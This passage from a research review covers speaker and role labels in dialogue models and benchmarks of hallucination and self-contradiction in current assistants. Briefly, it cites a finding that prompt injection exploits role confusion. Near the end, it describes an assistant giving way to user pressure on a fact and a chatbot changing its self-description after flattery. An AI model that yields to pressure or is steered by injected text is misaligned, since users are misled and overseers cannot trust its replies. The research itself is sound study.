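The token vector represents the word or piece of a word, and the position vector shows where it comes in the sequence. The type vector shows whether it belongs to the context or the target. The role vector, or role embedding, shows who wrote the message and is the same for every token in it.

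Whoever wrote the target reply is always role A, and any earlier messages by that person get the same label. The other participants become B, C and so on. Role A therefore means "the person whose reply comes next", and its vector contains nothing about any particular user. Three role vectors account for only 9,216 of the model's 11 billion parameters.

As an example, the table gives the labels for the Lisbon thread when Ana's last message is the target, along with the labels from the older scheme, which assumes that two people are taking turns.

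| Message | Author | Multi-party label | Alternating label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've just moved to Lisbon." | Ana | A | B |
| "I grew up there. I hate the hills." | Ben | B | A |
| "Ben, I love those hills!" | Carla | C | B |
| "Thanks, both. I still get lost every day." (target) | Ana | A | A |

The alternating labels attribute Ben's childhood in Lisbon to Ana and Ana's recent move to her partner. In another example from the same thread, Carla's message is the target, and the labels attribute Ana's move to Carla. They are right only in the shortest example, where Ben answers Ana.

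Such mistakes could teach a model to mix up speakers. Ana's last message, the target, makes sense from someone new to the city. With multi-party labels, the model can find the explanation in an earlier message with the same label. With alternating labels, that earlier message is labeled B, and the target shares label A with a message from someone who grew up in Lisbon. The model will predict the target better if it treats B's experience as A's own. After many such examples, it may do the same in a chat and tell a user who has just moved that it has just moved too.

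In a chat between one person and a bot, both schemes label the bot A and the person B, so any advantage of multi-party labels must come from pre-training. Bao and colleagues could not measure that advantage because they did not train a version with alternating labels or one with no labels. The earlier research they cite used speaker vectors to choose between existing replies and to identify whom a message addressed, not to write consistent replies.

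### Assumed speakers in EVA2.0

Gu and colleagues compared models with and without speaker labels while developing EVA2.0. Their data did not record who wrote each message, so they assumed that two people took turns in every conversation. When they added role tokens and role embeddings to a 300-million-parameter model, every automatic score fell.

| Test | Measure | Without labels | With assumed labels |
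|---|---|---|---|
| One message and a reply | Word overlap with the human reply | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| One message and a reply | BLEU | 1.63 | 1.29 |
| One message and a reply | Variety of wording | 53.4 | 45.6 |
| Longer conversations | Word overlap with the human reply | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Longer conversations | BLEU | 1.74 | 1.31 |
| Longer conversations | Variety of wording | 50.2 | 42.3 |

The EVA2.0 team left role information out of its final models. It argued that assuming two speakers per conversation had added noise to the data and made training harder, whereas PLATO-XL's data showed who had actually written each message.

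This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Alternating labels can hardly be wrong when a conversation has one message and one reply, yet word overlap fell by 2.9 points on the test with such conversations and by only 2.2 on longer ones. The training conversations were also short, averaging fewer than three messages, so many of their labels must have been correct. The role tokens or embeddings may have caused some other problem, but the team added both at once, so the scores don't show which was responsible.

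The result suggests that assumed labels can be worse than none, which supports Baidu's decision to replace them, but it does not show that true labels are better than none. It also provides little evidence about self-contradiction, since nobody rated the two versions for consistency.

### Labels that stay with a person

An earlier Microsoft experiment used true identities and measured consistency. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, began with a Twitter-trained chatbot that gave inconsistent answers about where it lived: Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England. They trained a second version with a separate vector for each of 74,003 Twitter users, and it received the user's vector at every step of writing a reply.

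The vectors lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts text, so lower is better. To test consistency, the researchers wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as which country and which city a person lives in. They collected answers for 20 users per pair, and five judges compared the versions with and without user vectors. Leaving out ties, the judges found the version with vectors more consistent in 56.7% of cases. They rated it clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases, compared with 1.6% for the version without them.

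This is evidence that speaker information can make a model more consistent, but the benefit was modest. One simulated user said both that it lived in Indonesia and that it was from England. The vectors also differ from PLATO-XL's labels. Each vector represents the same person in every conversation, so it can encode that person's nationality, job or way of writing. PLATO-XL's role A refers to someone new in each example, so the label can only help the model find what that person has said earlier in the conversation.

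The same study also gave the model information about the person it was addressing, using scripts from two television comedies. Adding a vector for the speaker lowered perplexity from 27.3 to 25.4, and then adding one for the addressee lowered it to 25.0. The second gain may have been small because the data were limited to about 70,000 lines by 13 characters.

In *Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory* (Xu, Gou and colleagues, 2022), Baidu tested labels closer to PLATO-XL's. The model received short descriptions of both the user and the chatbot and had to keep them apart. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-layer version of PLATO-2 on two-person conversations, with and without two kinds of label: a role embedding, and the phrase "system persona" or "user persona" in front of each description.

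| Version | Perplexity | Word overlap with the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, no added labels | 13.641 | 21.02 |
| 12 layers, role embedding | 13.387 | 20.98 |
| 12 layers, written labels | 13.553 | 21.28 |
| 12 layers, both | 13.377 | 21.59 |
| 32 layers, both | 9.380 | 22.61 |

In this experiment the labels were correct, and the two kinds of label together lowered perplexity by about 2%. Using the larger model lowered it by a further 30%. But better prediction does not necessarily mean fewer contradictions, and raters never compared the versions with and without labels.

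Xu and colleagues compared two 32-layer chatbots that both had speaker labels. One also had a memory that stored facts about the user and the chatbot separately and retrieved the relevant ones. It scored 0.87 out of 2 for consistency, compared with 0.40 for the one without the memory. Helping a chatbot find what each speaker had said therefore made it much more consistent, even when the labels were already correct.

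### Following a conversation with several speakers

Other experiments added speaker information to models that choose a reply from a list of candidates instead of writing one. *Speaker-Aware BERT for Multi-Turn Response Selection in Retrieval-Based Chatbots* (2020) reports that speaker embeddings raised its model's accuracy from 82.5% to 83.0% at choosing the next message in technical-support chats from ten candidates. Using speaker information to decide which messages the model reads made a larger difference. An older model picked the right reply from 100 candidates 32.2% of the time when it read the last 70 messages, and 37.5% of the time when it read about 25 messages selected with the help of speaker information.

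Knowing whom a message answers can also help. *Pre-training Multi-party Dialogue Models with Latent Discourse Inference* (2023) describes a model that inferred the addressee of each Reddit message during pre-training. The researchers also trained a version on the same data without this step, and one of its scores for identifying how messages in a chat relate to each other was 1.5 to 2 points lower. The amount of text cannot explain this difference.

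*EM Pre-training for Multi-party Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) tested a model that wrote replies for group chats after pre-training on inferred addressees. Its scores dropped sharply when the researchers used the initial, error-prone addressee labels without repeatedly correcting them. Poor labels may have hurt EVA2.0 in the same way. Pre-training on the same conversations with a general method that did not use addressees also produced lower scores than the full method.

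*Self- and Pseudo-self-supervised Prediction of Speaker and Key-utterance for Multi-party Dialogue Reading Comprehension* (2021) reports that adding a vector for each speaker's name only slightly improved a model's answers to questions about group conversations. Training the model to predict who had written a message helped more. However, an experiment at Facebook suggests that the same training does not help a chatbot stay in character.

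### Keeping a chatbot in character

In the most thorough experiment on mistaken identity, *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster and colleagues tried to stop the 2.7-billion-parameter Blender model from confusing itself with its partner in a fantasy game. The model's input included both characters' names, a description of its own character and the setting. The training data contained about 8,500 conversations between people playing such characters.

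The researchers also trained a separate classifier to decide which character would have written a given reply. It chose from 427 names, but because the input named both participants, the task was effectively a choice between two. With the whole conversation available, it was right 89.3% of the time. Another version could judge a reply word by word. In one conversation between a sea witch and a mermaid, its confidence that the sea witch was speaking rose from 55% after "Hey there" to 99.8% after the next word, "Mermaid!"

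For each version of the chatbot, crowdworkers held 100 conversations and marked the replies in which it mistook its identity. The percentages imply about 800 replies per version. The "window" in the table is how many tokens of text the model can read.

| Version | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with mistaken identity | Engagingness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.34% | 5% | – |
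| Original, 128-token window | 6.45% | 35.1% | 4.04 |
| Original, 1,024-token window | 7.35% | 38.4% | 4.16 |
| Penalty for out-of-character words, 128 | 10.51% | 43.0% | 3.87 |
| Also trained to identify the speaker, 1,024 | 10.00% | 49.0% | 4.21 |
| Re-ranking of finished replies, 128 | 5.56% | 34.7% | 4.14 |
| Re-attention to the character, 128 | 4.82% | 28.4% | 4.18 |
| Re-attention to the character, 1,024 | 4.00% | 23.8% | 4.34 |
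| Re-attention and re-ranking, 128 | 2.23% | 14.7% | 4.24 |

Neither change to the training goal helped. One used the classifier to find words that sounded like the wrong character and trained the model to avoid them. Shuster and colleagues suggest that too many other words could produce the same mistake. The other trained the model to identify the speaker of a reply as well as to write replies. Its error rate was 10.00%, compared with 7.35% for the original with the same window. A gap at least this large would occur about 6 times in 100 if the true rates were equal, so the training may not have made the problem worse.

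Re-attention was more successful. When the original model generates a word, it attends to its reply so far and then to the whole input. The new version then attends again, to a short extract containing the names, the character description and, in the best version, the setting. This step reuses existing parameters, so the model does not get bigger.

The results depended on which part of the input the model processed again. The researchers used the classifier to measure how often replies fit the character, and the original long-window model scored 88.4%. The score was 88.3% when the model processed the whole input, including the conversation, a second time. It rose to 92.6% when the model processed the names, description and setting two extra times. The original model already had access to this information, so the improvement must come from making it more prominent.

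In re-ranking, the model writes several candidate replies and the classifier picks the one that best fits the character. Combining this with re-attention reduced mistaken identity to 2.23% of replies, about a third of the original rate. With the longer window, the rate for the same combination was 3.60%, so chance may have contributed to the best result. Even the best version made the error in almost three times as many conversations as people did.

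The researchers also used the classifier to steer word choice while the model was writing, but this did not help further. In the short-window model with re-attention, the classifier's score was slightly higher than when it re-ranked only finished replies (95.3% versus 95.2%), but crowdworkers found more mistaken identity (4.07% versus 2.23%). The DECODE contradiction detector's scores likewise became less reliable once researchers used it to choose replies.

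### Why recognizing the speaker was not enough

After the additional training, the model could identify the speaker 87.4% of the time, nearly as often as the separate classifier. It still did not use this ability to stay in character. Shuster and colleagues leave the reason open, but the design of the task probably explains it.

Identifying a speaker is easier than writing as that speaker, because a finished reply contains clues. The classifier confidently identified the sea witch as the speaker only after she had addressed the mermaid by name. A model writing that greeting must choose the name without that clue. In addition, extra layers identified the speaker from the model's internal vectors, while the original output layer chose the next word. Training rewarded the model for making the speaker's identity readable by the extra layers, but did not require the output layer to use it.

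Mistaken identity fell to 4.43% when the researchers combined speaker identification with a re-attention step, in which the model selected parts of the input to look at again. This result fits the explanation above, because re-attention gave the model another way to use information about the speaker while writing. However, crowdworkers did not test re-attention without speaker identification, so its separate effect is unknown.

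The errors also suggest that the model failed to use what it had read. In one exchange, the model was playing a helper but called itself "a poor hunter", which was its partner's role. It had given "hunter" a probability of 0.39 and "helper" 0.12. Attention maps for another example showed that the original model put almost no weight on the characters' names, while the model with re-attention focused heavily on them.

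These experiments did not test role embeddings, which mark the model's own earlier messages. Re-attention instead directs the model's attention back to the character it is playing. The findings still weaken Baidu's explanation, because they show that a model can write inconsistently even when it has information about who is speaking and can report it.

### Role markers in current chat formats

Current assistants get speaker labels in another form, the chat template. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training language models, describes how the template turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens. Special tokens separate the messages, and each message is labelled "system" (the developer's instructions), "user" or "assistant". The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Developers fine-tune the model on conversations in this format, so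 it learns to continue as the assistant.

Like PLATO-XL's role A, the assistant role marks both the model's earlier messages and the one it is about to write. But the model learns the format mainly in fine-tuning, and the label appears at the start of a message instead of being added to every token. The book's example template also requires user and assistant messages to alternate, so it assumes two speakers, as the first PLATO did. To use it for a group chat, a developer would have to label every human participant "user" and write their names in the text to tell them apart.

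A model may not use the speaker labels in its input format. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message and examined how 25 open-weight models processed it. In 13 models, the internal vectors for the assistant version were clearly distinct from those for the other two. Only seven of those 13 also recognized the message as their own when asked who wrote it. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. The other 12 models neither represented assistant messages distinctly nor recognized them as their own.

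The researchers then edited the internal vectors in six of the models that recognized their own messages. In an assistant message, they changed only a small part of each vector, to the values it would have had if the same text were a user message. The models almost entirely stopped claiming the message as their own. The reverse edit made them more likely to claim a user's message, though the size of the effect varied widely.

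The same edits changed behavior in a guessing game. One message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number, and the model had to act as either the chooser or the guesser. The model was not asked who had written the message. In every setting where the unedited model could play the game, at least one edit changed its role as the researchers had predicted. Unlike the speaker-identification training in *Am I Me or You?*, this experiment shows that a model's internal mark of who wrote a message can affect what it does next.

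Larger models did not reliably have such a mark. Models with more total parameters were somewhat more likely to have one and to recognize their own messages (a rank correlation of 0.42). But two models with 9 billion parameters set their own messages apart at every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion lacked the mark. This is some evidence that a large enough model will not always keep track of speakers, although the study did not count contradictions.

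*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when a message's writing style conflicts with its role tag, models identify the role more by the style than by the tag.

### When a model treats an error as its own

Speaker labels can affect factual accuracy too. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other versions, they put the identical claim in a user message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. They counted how often the model explicitly rejected the claim.

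With the most effective label, explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with no clear change in the other two. On math problems, Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of the wrong claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected 87% when they also appeared as stored memory. Each combination had only 30 problems, but an effect that large is unlikely to be chance.

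Part of the increase may come from repeating the claim, because the first version contained it only once. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim to one model inside brackets or tags that did not name a role. They concluded that setting the claim apart explained some of the increase and the role label explained more. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so an increase in explicit corrections did not mean an increase in correct final answers.

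A model that rarely rejects its own statements may contradict itself less but also correct fewer of its errors. Researchers who test speaker labels should therefore measure factual errors and contradictions separately.

### Labels from each speaker's point of view

Among experiments with current models, *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) comes closest to PLATO-XL's way of assigning roles. It had two models talk to each other, one as a client with a detailed persona and the other as an adviser. In the standard setup, the client model received an ordinary transcript with role labels. In the new one, whichever model was about to write received a transcript that marked its own messages "self" and the other model's "partner". PLATO-XL does the same when it assigns role A to the author of the target.

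The wording and order of the messages stayed the same, as did the models, personas and decoding method. Two trained annotators looked for "echoing", in which at least one message fits the partner's role better than the writer's. The table shows the percentage of conversations with echoing under the standard labels.

| Client model | GPT-4o-mini as adviser | DeepSeek-V3.2 as adviser | Qwen-Plus as adviser |
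|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the new labels, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. A language model acting as judge still flagged 3% to 24% of those conversations, but the annotators disagreed. Even if some borderline cases are open to dispute, this is strong evidence that speaker labels can affect how often a model takes over its partner's role.

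The labels did less to keep the client's persona stable. They show which messages belong to the model, but the model must still use those messages to stay consistent. Luo and Laban regularly asked the client model about its persona's concerns, emotions and motivations, and compared the answers with those it gave before the conversation. They measured the change as one minus the similarity of the two answers, so zero means no change. The new labels reduced this measure by 0.006 to 0.042, and one of the nine reductions could easily be due to chance.

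Speaker labels may explain only part of PLATO-XL's apparent improvement. PLATO-XL gave 11 fewer inconsistent English replies than PLATO-2. If role confusion made up the same small share of PLATO-2's inconsistent replies as it did of the contradictions in CDConv, removing it would account for only about 3 of those 11. To explain most of the drop, the labels would also have to prevent many other kinds of contradiction.

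*SPASM* relabeled the input of models that were already trained, so it does not show whether true speaker labels in pre-training have a similar effect. Luo and Laban's method could extend to larger groups by giving each partner a separate label, as PLATO-XL does, but they tested it only with two speakers.

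## Factual errors in multi-turn conversations with current assistants

Even an assistant that keeps track of who said what can repeat its own mistakes. It receives the whole conversation before each reply, so a false statement in its first answer becomes part of the input for its second. Single-turn tests cannot detect this problem, and results on short questions are weak evidence about errors in long, detailed answers.

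*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested current assistants on longer answers over three turns. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Each question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

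The assistant must cite specific sources and describe their contents correctly, usually from memory, even when the opening question looks easy. One such question, which a textbook could answer in a page, is how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. Half the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and the legal instructions require the exact page or section of each source. Error rates on this benchmark are therefore much higher than we would expect in everyday use.

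### How the judge checks a citation

For law, research and medicine, an automatic judge checks that each claim's source exists and matches the details in the citation, and that the source's text fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited a paper on the SimpleQA benchmark but wrote that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

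The judge first extracts individual claims from the answer, skipping hedges and statements of uncertainty. It then searches the web up to five times per claim, opens promising pages and PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text. GPT-5-mini compares the claim with this text. By contrast, Google's SAFE method reads only the short excerpts in search results, so it can miss evidence deep in a document.

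Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often their labels matched, and how often three automatic judges matched the labels the students agreed on.

| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
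| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

In a second check of 100 legal claims, a person agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content decisions. The judge is accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but small ones could come from its mistakes.

It is also strict, rejecting one reference because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. A true claim can therefore count as a hallucination, so the rates measure how reliably models cite sources as well as how often they state falsehoods.

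Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge reads the whole response instead. It flags a response that installs or imports software that doesn't exist, or that uses a nonexistent function, such as "read_jsonl" in the Python library pandas. The programming rates are shares of responses, while the others are shares of claims.

### Larger tiers made fewer errors

OpenAI and Anthropic sell each generation of models in several tiers, from small and cheap to large and expensive. The table gives hallucination rates without web search.

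| Subject | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 77.3% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 67.1% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Research | 96.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Medicine | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Programming | 71.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
| Average | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |

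The average fell with each higher model tier in both families. These averages cover up to 1,500 claims in each of three subjects and 600 programming responses, so chance can't explain gaps of 13 to 20 points between the lowest and highest tiers. Most of the improvement was in law and programming. In medicine, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini.

Fan and colleagues attribute the GPT-5 results to model size, but the tiers differ in other ways. The training data for nano and mini ended in May 2024, four months earlier than for GPT-5. That probably made little difference, because the research papers and medical guidelines predate both cutoffs, but the companies may also have used different training text or methods for each tier. Upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, both with reasoning turned off, lowered the average by 13.0 points, about as much as moving from nano to GPT-5 (13.3 points). Without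 parameter counts, neither improvement can be credited to scale alone.

HalluHard's results are easier to reconcile with AA-Omniscience, where larger models knew more but were not reliably better at abstaining. Because HalluHard mostly leaves out expressions of uncertainty, its hallucination rate is closest to a model's error rate when it does answer, which should fall as the model learns more facts. The rate doesn't measure whether larger tiers are better at recognizing what they don't know.

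The benchmark also doesn't reward completeness. Fan and colleagues check at most five claims per answer, which they say makes models with longer and shorter answers comparable. This stops long answers from dominating the results, but a model that makes only a few safe claims would still score well.

### Reasoning and web search

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table compares the average effect of reasoning and web search with the differences between tiers and generations.

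| Change | Before | After | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 | 85.1% | 71.8% | −13.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 60.0% | −19.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 58.8% | −13.0 |
| Reasoning added to GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% | −7.0 |
| Reasoning added to GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% | −5.0 |
| Reasoning added to DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% | +1.0 |
| Search added to GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% | −15.6 |
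| Search added to Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% | −29.8 |

Reasoning reduced hallucinations in the two GPT models but not in DeepSeek's, and more reasoning did not always help further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The judge found about 588 hallucinations among the 1,267 claims it checked without reasoning, and about 380 among 1,477 at the high setting, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims.

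For Opus 4.5, the hallucination rate on legal questions hardly changed between the low and high settings (46.2% and 44.8%). But its answers at the high setting contained more claims, so the number of hallucinations among the claims checked rose from about 547 to 651. A user who asks for a more thorough answer may therefore get more errors, even if each claim is just as reliable.

Web search had a larger effect than reasoning. It also helped Opus 4.5 by more than the gap between Haiku and Opus, as we might expect given that older chatbots improved sharply with retrieval. Nearly all of this benefit came in research and medicine, where Opus's error rates fell from about 85% to below 30%. Its error rate fell by 12 points in law and rose by 3 points in programming, though the rise could be chance.

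Search was much better at preventing wrong references than at ensuring that real sources supported the claims. In the next table, subtracting wrong references from all hallucinations gives the share of claims that correctly cited a real source but went beyond its contents.

| Research questions | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% |
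| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

For GPT-5.2, almost all of the benefit came from better references. Fan and colleagues point out that models often could not open the PDFs they found, so they may have cited papers after seeing only a summary. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited more research papers, which may explain part of Claude's advantage. A working link is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has described a source correctly.

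### How errors carry over

Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine rose as the conversation continued. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their earlier mistakes. They counted how often an incorrect reference from the first answer to a research question reappeared.

Across the seven models examined, 137 of 1,860 incorrect first-turn references, or about 7%, returned in later turns. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166). Because so few returned, exact repetition can explain only part of the rise. A model could also build on a false claim without repeating its citation.

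Even the repeated references do not prove that the first answer caused the later errors. The same model might generate the same fabricated reference in a new conversation, because its parameters have not changed. Follow-up questions also tend to require more specific details, which are harder to recall. A direct test would be to correct the first answer in half the conversations, leave it unchanged in the other half, and ask the same follow-up questions in both.

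Chen and colleagues found that models are less likely to reject a wrong claim when it appears in their own reasoning. The same may be true of wrong claims in their earlier replies, which carry the assistant's label, but the experiment did not test ordinary conversations.

In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn. These conversations often began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function. The scoring may also have contributed, because one invented function flags a whole response and a shorter response has fewer chances to contain one. Longer conversations therefore do not always produce more errors, and the effect depends partly on whether the user's questions become broader or narrower.

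### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions to find out when models guess. Some asked about obscure but real artworks and papers, such as a six-citation paper on blood plasma donors. Others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers that did not exist. Further questions covered obscure or invented details in history, geography and science, including the height of the fictional Mount Everbriar.

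Models abstained more often on the invented artworks and papers and hallucinated more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure titles appear in the training text just enough to encourage a guess, while invented ones don't appear there in any consistent way. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess.

Given this result, a model could pass an honesty test that uses made-up people or events and still invent an author for a real but little-known paper. Reasoning again had mixed effects. It made GPT-5.2 abstain much more often, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

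The programming results also suggest that models hallucinate more with less familiar languages. Without reasoning, GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its responses for Python and 62.0% for Elixir, a much less widely used language.

### Error rates in real conversations

HalluHard compares models on difficult questions, but it can't show how often people encounter errors, because that depends on what they ask. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results from real ChatGPT use, gives error rates for four models that could search the web. The last column follows from the first and third.

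| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

OpenAI describes the reasoning version of GPT-5 as the successor to o3 and the other version as the successor to GPT-4o. The reasoning version made about 15% fewer claims per response than o3 but about 70% fewer incorrect ones, so making fewer claims can explain only a small part of the improvement. Baidu's hallucination scores for PLATO-XL lacked this check on the number of claims. However, the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI changed the model's size, training or use of search.

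GPT-5 with reasoning had an average hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, while 4.5% of its claims on real traffic contained errors. The two tests used different questions and definitions of error, and search was available only in the second, so neither figure is a general error rate for the model.

Error rates can differ even between tests that aim to represent ordinary use. In OpenAI's later test, which used prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, the same model had a lower share of incorrect claims than on real traffic but a higher share of responses with a major error. The two tests evidently count claims or major errors differently, so combining their results into one trend would be misleading. Aigazine reports that in the later test GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking, with 1.5% of its claims incorrect and major errors in 8.8% of its responses, and that GPT-5.2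 Thinking then improved on both rates.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tests more recent models on conversations in which users reported a factual error. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on these conversations. On high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. These percentages show relative improvement but not how many errors remain. A 52.5% drop could be from 40% to 19% or from 2% to about 1%.

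OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the same kind of test in September 2026. The test measured whether the model made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings with little reasoning. The second measure shows whether a mistake that bothered a real user has gone away, which invented questions cannot show.

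However, choosing conversations this way can favor a new model. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%. On conversations where users caught the first model making a mistake, the second will look much better. OpenAI drew the conversations from users of its earlier models, which may have included Sol. Users also report only the errors they notice, so the test can miss the most convincing ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in normal use.

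OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for Sol. This benchmark appears to be the test described elsewhere in the announcement, which measures misleading claims about the model's own abilities rather than errors about the world.

### Errors that a fact check would miss

In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,875 real conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, chosen from a collection that a filter had flagged as likely to contain problems. They found a substantial problem in 1,354 of them. In 643 of those (47.5%), the chatbot had failed to use the conversation properly, for example by forgetting a condition or relying on a value that the user had since changed. Most of the others involved hallucinations, failed tools, weak subject knowledge, or safety and refusal problems. Because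 of the filter, these figures don't show how common such problems are in everyday use.

In one of their examples, a user mentions having a cat and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers that are easy to keep at home. A chatbot that recommends lilies may describe them accurately, but they are poisonous to cats. A fact checker that reads only the last answer could approve every claim in it.

Ye and colleagues wrote 209 new test conversations, each with 12 to 76 turns and a known correct answer, because the real conversations are hard to reproduce and the cause of each failure in them is hard to isolate. GPT-5.5, the best of the 22 model configurations they tested, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. This standard is demanding, since a single task could have up to 176 requirements and the researchers had selected tasks that models found difficult.

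## Self-contradiction and loss of identity in current models

Forgetting what a user said is different from self-contradiction. If a chatbot forgets that the user has a cat and recommends lilies, which are poisonous to cats, it has made a bad mistake but has not contradicted itself, because it had said nothing about lilies before. Tests of long conversations often count both faults together, so their scores don't show how often a model contradicts itself. Other tests measure this more closely. Some compare two answers sampled in the same context, some look for conflicts between the turns of one conversation, and some check whether a model stays in an assigned character. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

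### Two answers in the same context

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, had four models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. They used a small program to split each sentence into facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They then gave the model the text preceding the sentence, the subject and the relation, but not the object, and asked for a new sentence. In one example, ChatGPT had written that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955. When asked to complete "He was born", it wrote 1960.

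Two annotators judged whether each new sentence conflicted with the original one.

| Model | Sentences with a triggered contradiction |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 19.0% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 22.9% |

Someone reading the original description would have seen only the 1955 date. A triggered contradiction therefore shows the model's uncertainty about a fact, but doesn't show that a user would see two conflicting statements. It also reveals a factual error, because two contradictory sentences can't both be true. Freeman was born in 1957, so both of ChatGPT's dates were wrong. Both sentences were wrong in 63.1% of its contradictions. But a model that gives the same wrong date every time will pass this test.

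The stronger models did better, but the results are weak evidence about the effect of size. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, and Llama 2 and Vicuna differ in training as well as size. The researchers also generated the second sentence with almost no randomness for the OpenAI models and much more for the other two. The extra randomness might have produced more conflicts, though they report that their results were robust to such settings.

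Retrieval reduced these contradictions. On short factual questions, Mündler and colleagues detected them in 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers without retrieval and 12.7% with it. For Llama 2, the rate fell from 38.0% to 21.5%. This suggests that sampled contradictions come more from missing knowledge than from losing track of a conversation. Speaker labels are unlikely to prevent them, since the model's first answer is not in its context when it generates the second.

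### When a change of answer is justified

An assistant contradicts itself if, for example, it tells a tourist that a museum is closed on Mondays and then suggests a Monday visit two messages later, even though the tourist has said nothing more about opening hours.

In another conversation, the tourist replies, "I phoned them, and they open on Mondays in August", and the assistant justifiably moves the visit to Monday. In a third, the tourist says only, "Really? I'm sure it's open on Mondays", and the assistant gives in to the pressure, answering, "You're right, it is." A contradiction detector that compares only the assistant's messages would find the same conflict in all three conversations.

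A chatbot that gives way to the user can also contradict what it said about itself. In one dialogue from Wen and colleagues' dataset, a chatbot says it is afraid of deep water, but after the user praises diving, it calls its own dive unforgettable. ChatGPT wrote this dialogue on request, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is.

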